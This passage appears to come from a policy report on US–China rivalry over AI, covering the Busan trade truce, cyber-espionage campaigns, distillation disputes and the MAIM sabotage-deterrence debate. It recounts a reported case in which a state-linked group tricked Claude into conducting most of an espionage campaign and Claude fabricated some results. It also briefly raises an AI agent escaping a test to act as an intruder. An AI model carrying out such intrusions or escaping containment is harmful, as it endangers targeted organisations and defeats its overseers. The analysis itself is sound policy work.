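The other view is that both sides stopped because the exchange was hurting them. China's exports to the United States fell by 19.5% in 2025, to about $432 billion. In a second study, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2026) judges that the tariffs clearly hurt Beijing, but that Trump's policies benefited China overall. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, argue that stability after Busan rests on mutual vulnerability. China also made concessions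 at Busan, which it would have had little reason to do if it were not under pressure.

The trade figures support this second view less than they first appear to. China's total exports grew by 5.5% in the same year, as companies sold more in Southeast Asia and Africa, although some of those goods may have continued to the United States. An American factory that needed a particular magnet could not adjust as quickly, so China probably had more leverage in the short run.

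Even so, China did not achieve dominance. It got the United States to suspend a rule that was six weeks old, but the chip controls of the previous three years stayed in place. The best reading is that rare earths let China stop further American escalation but not reverse existing controls. Trump's approval of H200 sales five weeks later could count as a delayed concession, but it was not among the published Busan terms, and Beijing then limited purchases of the chip.

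China's advantage may also be temporary. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* describes a more optimistic American view that Trump accepted a "tactical détente" to gain time for reducing dependence on Chinese suppliers. Those who hold this view largely concede that China had leverage in 2025, but they expect the balance to shift toward the United States within a few years. China is using the same time to make more of its own chips.

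### What made stepping down possible

Officials could end most of the measures, such as tariffs, licence requirements and port fees, by signing a notice, without anyone having to repair or return anything. Signing a notice can't take back a stolen model or restore a ruined training run, so the Busan truce is a poor guide to how the two countries would climb down from the higher rungs.

The deal also let the two sides trade like for like. Each suspended its port fees in return for the other doing the same, which required little argument about value. Neither leader had to explain why he had given up something important for something minor.

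Direct contact between the leaders mattered because only they could overrule their own agencies. The June call restarted stalled talks, and at Busan Trump agreed to shelve a rule his Commerce Department had issued a month earlier. Jia gives a similar case from the spring, when the State Department prepared to revoke some Chinese students' visas but the move stopped after Trump said publicly that the students were welcome. Officials did much of the preparation for Busan, holding five rounds of talks by Jia's count, so the presidents had a nearly finished package to approve in their 70-minute meeting.

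Suspending measures for fixed terms let both governments stop escalating without conceding the principle. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the Affiliates Rule from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and reinstated it from 10 November 2026. Washington could tell its critics that the rule still existed, while Beijing got a year without it. The drawback was that the rule would return by default, without anyone deciding to escalate, if the two governments quarrelled or missed the deadline.

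### The first expiry

Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce on 23 September 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng and nearly seven weeks before the deadline. He said the two sides wanted to see whether they could do "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). He also said that China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that the larger deal under discussion, a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts, was still unfinished in November.

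The formal extensions followed in early November. Negotiators spoke by video on Friday the 6th, and that day the US trade representative extended both the suspension of the shipping measures and 178 tariff exemptions, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on Monday the 9th, a day before the rule would have returned. China announced that Monday that it was extending its own suspensions of tariffs, port fees and restrictions on 27 American organisations. Some of these suspensions are partial, since Chinese exporters must still apply for permission to supply sensitive goods to 16 of the 27, though the commerce ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements.

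The truce did not stop new measures, since the American rule on remote access to chips followed about a week later. Wang (2026) reports in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* that China nevertheless renewed the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, three days before the suspension ran out. The renewal is the best evidence that the truce could withstand new measures, because China could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

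If the governments kept extending the truce by two months instead of a year, they would have to renew it six times a year, and a dispute over something else could end it each time. China's tariff commission said in November that it would adjust its own tariffs in response to what the United States did next. American courts have struck down the emergency tariffs that began the exchange, and Washington has said it will replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices.

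## Espionage, model theft and cyber operations

The published terms of the Busan truce covered tariffs, export controls, port fees and soybeans, and neither government promised to spy less. Most of what the two states do to each other in secret belongs on rung 5 of the eight-rung ladder, but some of it is hard to tell apart from preparation for sabotage (rung 6) or open attack (rung 7).

### What rivals tolerate

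Governments accept a good deal of spying because they do it themselves. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel and security-clearance records of about 22 million people from one of its offices. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but added that you had to "salute the Chinese for what they did" and that his own agencies would have done the same given the chance.

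Other secret acts meet with less understanding.

| Act | What the state gains | How far rivals tolerate it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Knowledge of the other side's plans and people | Widely, despite public complaints | Both do it, and nothing stops working |
| Stealing weights or designs | A copy of a valuable product | Less | The thief's companies gain at the victim's expense |
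| Distillation | Training data made from a model's answers | They disagree about whether it is wrong | The user only asks questions, and companies everywhere do it |
| Placing access for later use | The option to disrupt a service when it chooses | Hardly at all | It threatens civilians and has little value as intelligence |
| Disruption | Damage or delay | Least | The victim loses something at once |

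The distinction between stealing state secrets and stealing commercial ones is largely American. In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to benefit its companies. The security firm FireEye counted more than 60 break-ins a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began before the agreement, so Xi's promise cannot explain all of it. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

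AI makes this line harder to draw. A leading model is a commercial product, but a government that regards AI as strategic infrastructure may consider the weights a legitimate target, like the plans of a fighter jet. The best-documented case so far involved designs rather than weights, in files describing the chips and data centres that Google used to train models. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026, which in US law means that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government asked for it.

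Access gained for later use stays on rung 5 until the intruder uses it to disrupt or damage something. An analyst should still record it separately from ordinary spying, because the intruder could move to rung 6 or 7 within minutes and the victim can't be sure that it won't.

### Intrusions that Washington attributes to Beijing

Two Chinese campaigns, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, show the difference between placing access and collecting information.

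Microsoft and the US government disclosed the hacking group Volt Typhoon in May 2023. In February 2024 US agencies reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies argued that the choice of targets did not fit espionage, since a small water utility has few secrets worth stealing. They reasonably inferred that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

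China's national virus-response centre replied that US intelligence had invented the campaign and that the hackers were a criminal ransomware group. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a closed meeting in Geneva four months earlier. The Americans present took these remarks as an admission that linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. If the Americans understood correctly, Beijing was using the access as a signal while publicly denying that it existed.

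Salt Typhoon, a hacking group whose intrusions became public in autumn 2024, broke into at least nine US telecoms companies. It took call records and listened to the calls of a small number of people in government and politics. In August 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its American and foreign partners issued an advisory describing a sustained effort by Chinese state-sponsored groups to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure around the world. The advisory's title presented the purpose as espionage. An intruder in a telephone network can collect intelligence but could also shut down the service, so the same access is consistent with either espionage or preparation for disruption. Beijing denied involvement.

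A year later, on 26 August 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cyber National Mission Force named another group in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The NSA's press release (2026) also uses "China-linked", a weaker term than the previous year's "state-sponsored". The wording affects where the group's operations belong on the ladder, because a group can be based in China without working for the government.

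The American attributions rest on more than one government's word. Victims and security companies examined many of the same intrusions, and allied agencies co-signed the 2025 advisory. But outsiders still have to trust the accusers about the link between the hackers and the officials who direct them, because the best evidence of that link usually comes from the accusers' own spying.

### Chinese accusations against US agencies

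China's accusations have become more specific. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they accused of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games for the NSA. On 19 October 2025, eleven days before the Busan summit, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the operation began in 2022 with staff members' phones and later used 42 hacking tools. It warned that tampering with the time signal could disrupt communications, finance and power supply.

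The US embassy did not directly address the charge about the time centre, but called China the most active cyber threat to American networks. Few outsiders have been able to check the Chinese account. The general claim that the NSA spies on Chinese institutions is easy to believe, however, because documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker.

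The ministry's warning about power and finance is much like the American case about Volt Typhoon. Each government sees the other's presence in its infrastructure as preparation for an attack, and each presumably describes its own as intelligence work. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. A state may enter a rival's network only to get warning of attacks, but a rival that finds the intrusion cannot tell that its purpose was defensive.

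### AI systems as instruments of espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed what it described as the first large cyber-espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. It had detected the campaign in mid-September. A group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each operation. Claude also made up some results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

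China's embassy in Washington said China was not involved. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to test the attribution. This casts more doubt on who was responsible than on what happened, since Anthropic could read the exchanges on its own servers. In February 2026 Google reported a more limited case, in which APT31, a group Western governments tie to Chinese state security, had used Google's Gemini model to look for weaknesses in American targets.

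Both disclosures came from American companies monitoring their own products, so they reveal little about how American agencies use AI against China. They also leave out any group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because no company keeps a record of that use.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, does not require a break-in. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They published a paper about it. Distillation gives the student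 only some of the teacher's skills, and the student's developer still needs chips.

American companies object to the scale of Chinese distillation of their models and to the deception involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later told senators that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September it had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, as The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports. Better detection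 may explain part of the increase. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors wanted to know how easily a rival could copy its product.

The US government took up the accusation in stages. The White House issued a memorandum in April, and in July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's most powerful public model, Claude Fable 5, for large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said the companies spread requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection.

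Whether the dispute belongs on rung 5 depends on Beijing's role in it. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies claimed that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". By the summary in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encouraged the companies but did not direct them. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct anyone to use American models. On this evidence, the campaigns are mainly the work of companies. The strongest reason to count them as acts of state is that Beijing has known of the complaint since at least July, when US Commerce officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended the technique and was open to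 acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Beijing's public defence has changed somewhat. The Ministry of Commerce first responded to the charge over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which rejected it as lacking any evidence. The spokesperson argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on copying them. This somewhat weakens the claim that K3 came mostly from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older models, and CyberScoop reports that the September advisory listed 18 such models for Moonshot alone. In September the ministry put more emphasis on its claims that distillation is normal and that American companies do it to Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

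The legal position partly supports China. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June. American developers are also poorly placed to complain, because authors and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. The use of fake accounts is harder to defend, and China's replies have concentrated on distillation itself.

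How much the practice has helped China is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. An internal DeepSeek estimate falls between these views. The company's researchers reckoned in October that losing all access to distillation could lengthen their lag behind the best US models to nine months, from about three to six, The News International reports. By that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, which is a large share of the gap but much too little to explain how the company builds its models.

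American companies have done most of the work to stop distillation of their models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical Chinese account, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint mechanism against it. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic added safeguards that limit how users can extract a model's reasoning. It also notes that Washington had not put the accused developers on the Entity List for distillation.

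Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because these defences had improved, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The November rule on rented computing power could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost its computing power abroad. The sources were anonymous, and developers have a reason to blame the US government for their delays.

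China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. When a private company closes fake accounts, Beijing has much less to retaliate against than it would if the US imposed a new sanction. This may be why the quarrel had produced so few official measures by the autumn, despite the severity of the accusations.

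### Do cyber operations lead to wider conflict?

Most research suggests that cyber operations rarely lead to escalation. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) found 110 publicly known cyber incidents, grouped into 45 longer disputes, among 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 pairs had any incidents, and most incidents were minor. In a later study using weekly records of how states treated each other, they found that most kinds of cyber operation had no clear effect on relations. The exception was denial of service, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it fails. These attacks do little lasting damage but are visible to everyone.

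Even during a war, hacking and fighting may have little influence on each other. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared about 1,800 cyberattacks and 26,000 acts of violence in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. Neither side's cyberattacks produced a measurable change in the other's fighting.

One explanation is that people see a firebreak between cyberattacks and attacks with conventional or nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with a survey experiment in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). American respondents read about an attack on the United States, and the means of attack varied while the effects stayed comparable. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force when the attacker had used computers, which suggests that they did not judge the attack by its damage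 alone.

The firebreak has limits. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of conventional and cyber terrorist attacks. The cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people. Another experiment, by Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023), suggests that part of the restraint comes from doubt about who was responsible. If so, restraint would weaken as attribution became more certain. All of these studies surveyed the public, mostly in the United States, so they are weak evidence about how a Chinese leader would respond.

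In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis make the main argument against relying on past restraint. They accept that cyber operations can work as a safety valve in quiet times, but think they make escalation more likely in an acute crisis. In June 2019, for example, Trump called off an air strike on Iran and US forces carried out a cyberattack instead. In an acute crisis, however, a state that expects war has a reason to strike first, because cyberattacks work best by surprise and a defender can close an intruder's access at any time.

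The published data can hardly settle this, because nuclear powers have had so few acute crises with each other since cyber operations became common. One case that wasn't between two nuclear powers fits the argument. In May 2019, during an ongoing exchange of rockets and air strikes, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers.

By this argument, access like Volt Typhoon's is more dangerous in the US–China rivalry than its rung suggests. In an ordinary year, American engineers can find and remove it without much risk. During a confrontation over Taiwan, the same clean-up could persuade Chinese commanders that they must use their access now or lose it. The firebreak may also fail if a power cut kills hospital patients. The evidence for restraint is therefore good for the conditions that have prevailed for most of 2026, but poor for a confrontation over Taiwan, when restraint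 would matter most.

### Speed, scale and attribution with stronger AI

The speed of AI cyberattacks is dangerous mainly in a crisis. If AI agents can enter a network and spread through it in minutes, a defender must let software respond or lose the network. Two automated systems could then react to each other several times before a person on either side decides anything.

A shortage of skilled staff has always limited how many networks an agency can enter at once, but Anthropic's case suggests that a small team can now supervise many intrusions. More intrusions give victims more chances to mistake intelligence collection for preparation for an attack. They also weaken the rule that routine spying is background, because the amount that counts as routine would keep rising.

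AI could make attribution harder or easier. Investigators recognise groups partly by their tools and habits, and AI can write new tools for each operation or imitate another group's. On the other hand, a company whose model does the hacking holds a detailed record of it, though attackers can avoid this by running models themselves. A newer source of doubt is that the intruder may be an AI agent that escaped from a test, with no state behind it.

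### The cryptography disclosure

In early December 2026, a discovery by AI also raised the stakes for espionage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called for the replacement of older encryption to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) explained that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to publish, and they did not name any algorithms.

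The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so programmers cannot fix them with an ordinary software update and must switch to different algorithms. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the flaws. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and US agencies had also seen no "immediate and widespread threat".

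Discovering a weakness is not a move on the ladder, because it does nothing to the rival, but it changes what each side may fear. Washington knew about the weaknesses before Beijing did, and Chinese officials cannot tell whether American intelligence used them in the meantime. Chinese researchers learned from the announcement that there was something to find, and, as Anthropic noted, the United States is not the only country with AI labs.

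US and Chinese intelligence services now have a reason to collect encrypted messages quickly, before companies switch to new encryption. If the old encryption fails, they will be able to read the messages they have already recorded, whatever the owners install later, but messages sent after the switch will be harder to read. Most of this collection would stay on rung 5. However, some of the same cryptography may also protect software updates and commands to machines, and an intruder who could forge those could use them for sabotage.

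The public warning was also partly cooperative, because Chinese banks and power companies can read the NSA's advice and adopt the published standards. If Washington had kept quiet to preserve an advantage in spying, it would have left its own networks exposed to any Chinese lab that made the same discovery.

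## Sabotage and military attack on AI projects

The top three rungs of the eight-rung ladder are covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and physical attack. Analysts know them mostly from proposals. Neither government has announced that it would attack the other's AI projects, and in early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that either was considering such attacks.

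Most of the debate concerns mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals meet any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the idea in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper also supplied the upper half of the eight-rung ladder. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

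### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument's five premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to their critics.

They start from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. They put less weight on any particular weapon than on speed. AI systems working as scientists and engineers would let that state develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and it might eventually be able to disarm a nuclear power.

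James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that even AGI could reliably destroy another country's nuclear forces in one strike, or stop the missiles that survived. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, the leader in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But MAIM requires only that the rival's leaders fear domination. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true.

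The next premise is that no promise would calm this fear, because nobody could force a dominant state to keep it. The leading state might also lose control of its AI system, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

Hendrycks and Khoja then agree with those who expect a lead to compound through recursive self-improvement. They argue that even a gap of a few months could become decisive, in reply to critics who doubt that either country will pull far ahead.

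The fourth premise is that rivals would notice in time. Intelligence agencies already spy on AI developers, and military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on foreign networks, so neither would need a new theory of superintelligence to begin.

Finally, AI projects are easy to damage. The largest ones need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too big and too hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and only a few suppliers make the essential hardware. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on competing.

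These premises imply that a state planning a bid for dominance should expect to lose its AI project, and so should not make the bid.

A government that fears falling behind can, however, copy the leader instead of attacking it. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could and then put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then make little sense, because it would damage the research that China hoped to take. Someone defending MAIM in the comments on a critical essay replied that stealing a model is arguably a form of MAIM too, since it narrows the gap between rivals. But if theft counts, the theory is hard to refute, because even a long period of ordinary espionage without sabotage would confirm it.

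### From spying to war

The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five steps. In the table, the last column gives what changes at the line above each step.

| Step | Place on the eight-rung ladder | What the attacker does | What changes at the next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 5 | Learns what the rival is building and where | The attacker starts to cause damage |
| Covert sabotage | 6 | Makes the project fail or underperform, in secret | The damage becomes obvious |
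| Overt cyberattack | 7 | Openly disrupts a data centre or its power supply | The attacker uses physical force |
| Strikes on data centres or power plants | 8 | Destroys the site | The targets no longer have to do with AI |
| Wider hostilities | 8 | Threatens or attacks the rival's other assets | None |

The eight-rung ladder combines the last two steps. They are worth separating in this debate because supporters of MAIM hope that a strike on one remote data centre could remain a single incident.

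At the second step, secrecy can prevent sabotage from serving as a warning. Large training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer may never learn that sabotage caused a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter without anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because a general expectation of sabotage is enough. But they also want early, mild acts to show the rival that it is approaching a line, and for that the victim must at least notice the act and have a good idea who was behind it.

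The line below physical force looks like a firebreak. If China crossed it with a strike on a data centre on the American mainland, even a limited attack could look like the start of a nuclear war. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear. American officers watching the launch might have to decide how to respond before the warhead landed.

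Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also offers a different ranking, which rises from cyberattacks through unattributed physical sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes to two forms of nuclear attack. This ranking puts a deniable explosion above a cyberattack, whereas the eight-rung ladder puts covert sabotage below an overt cyberattack. An analyst using the eight-rung ladder should record an explosion on rung 8 because of the force used, even if nobody knows who caused it.

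### Why both sides should know the ladder

Kahn's ladder could serve as a private checklist, but the MAIM ladder works only if the rival knows about it, because it is meant to discourage a project before anyone has to attack it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want both sides to know the ladder so that neither misreads a limited act. Suppose Chinese hackers shut down the cooling at an American data centre. If Washington has never heard of MAIM, it may conclude that a general attack on American infrastructure has begun. If both governments have discussed the ladder, Washington has reason to see the act as a warning about one project. But an attacker planning something larger would also want the first blow to look like a warning, so shared knowledge helps only if events over the next few days are consistent with a limited act.

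The stabilising measures they propose address different ways in which MAIM could go wrong.

Governments would talk regularly about which projects they consider intolerable. They would accept inspections, partly carried out by AI, and verify where chips are. Inspectors could then tell data centres that serve consumers from those automating AI research, so that the consumer ones would be spared from attack. States would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and develop cyberattacks that could disable a project without missiles.

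The most unusual measure is to leave one's own AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

But a poorly protected model, unlike a missile silo, is useful to a thief. Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM, drawn mainly from the original paper, includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. A developer would have to stop criminals and terrorists while leaving a superpower a way in. This compromise sits uncomfortably with the original paper's aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and no American company has an obvious reason to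 volunteer for it.

### Objections and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four, including clear red lines and clear attribution, and are unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this comparison is irrelevant. MAD depends on retaliation, so a state must know who attacked it and have weapons left to hit back. Under MAIM a state acts before the danger arrives, so it needs neither. This reply deals with some of the seven features but makes the others more important, because a state that acts first must know when to act.

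#### No clear red line

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. If American companies expand their data centres and automate their research in small steps, Beijing may never see a single step that justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which is a huge fleet of fully autonomous AI systems designing the next generation. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. David Abecassis, another critic, suspects that self-improvement could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

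The answer on ambiguity is only partly convincing. A government knows when it is attacking a power grid and can stay well away from the line, but an AI company might cross the line in its ordinary work. If the company had people approve the machines' designs once a day, and later only once a week, nobody could name the date on which research became fully autonomous. Vague threats would still make a cautious company slow down, but a rival could not use them to decide when to strike.

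#### Poor visibility of progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress towards superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread training across many sites or hide it underground. Even a project run in the open is hard to assess, because an outsider may know how many chips it has without knowing what its model can do.

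Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race itself. They argue that two rivals heading blindly towards superintelligence would have reason to panic even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the danger.

They are right that the ignorance would exist anyway. But the harm it does depends on what governments plan to do with the information. A false alarm wastes money if a state plans only to speed up its own research when a rival seems close, but it could start a war if the state plans to attack.

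AI projects may also become harder to observe. A reader commenting on Delaney's estimate noted that if training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years ($1 billion divided by 3⁵, or 243). The leading models may need far more by then. But if a small secret site could train a model able to improve itself, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough.

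#### Too many targets

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, raised the objection about targets in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), which appeared within days of the proposal. According to Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that leading AI development is highly concentrated. A rival could therefore disrupt one enormous site, or cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years, instead of bombing every data centre.

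The disagreement is partly about what an attack is meant to achieve. To interrupt one training run, a state might need to disable only one site for a few weeks. To keep the company from moving the work elsewhere, it would also have to disable the other suitable sites, and to set back the whole country for years, it would have to attack again whenever someone rebuilt. Longer delays require hitting more targets, so the RAND objection is strong against a plan to end a rival's AI programme and weaker against a plan to delay it by a few months. A delay that short may achieve little unless the two governments use it to negotiate.

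#### Threats that nobody believes

Chinese leaders know that an attack on American AI could bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they say declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not follow through on, so American officials might mistake a real one for a bluff.

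Rehman and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if everyone believed the threat of attack. If losing its project is the only penalty a state faces for carrying on, then carrying on is never worse than giving up. A state that gives up loses the project for certain, while one that carries on loses it only if the rival attacks successfully and otherwise wins the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is to tie the threat of attack to particular methods of AI development, such as fully automated research. A company that avoided those methods could keep its models, its customers and most of its plans, so giving way would be much less damaging than being attacked. They also argue that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race, because that government would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

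This fixes the logic only if both sides can tell forbidden methods from permitted ones, so answering the objection about belief also depends on red lines and visibility.

#### Hair-trigger instability

The most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because each side would plan to strike first. The nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that its own weapons would survive an attack, which removed the reason to strike first.

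Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to attack in any race for superintelligence. Without agreed steps, a frightened government might go straight to war. A ladder gives it milder options and gives the rival time to reconsider. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

Iran is a poor comparison because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China would each be attacking a country that could destroy its cities. The reply about milder options is better, and rivals' restraint after past cyber operations gives it some support. But MAIM would be tested when one side believed it had only weeks to act.

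On balance, the defenders are more convincing about hacking than about missile strikes, where the critics have the stronger case. Deniable interference with a rival's AI projects would only modestly extend what both states already do. Neither state has carried out a strike like one on a data centre against a nuclear power's homeland, and the decision to do so would rest on a forecast about software.

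### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, though a critic, still gives MAIM roughly one chance in four of working. The estimate assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage, and it multiplies three probabilities:

- China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
- Given that, China carries out attacks that delay US development by at least six months: 60%.
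- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney presents it as the chance that threats or acts of sabotage slow AI development by six months or more.

Halving any one factor halves the result to about 13%, so the calculation cannot show which doubt matters most. It also treats the other two factors as fixed, which is often unrealistic. As Delaney acknowledges, Beijing would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to fight back.

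| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
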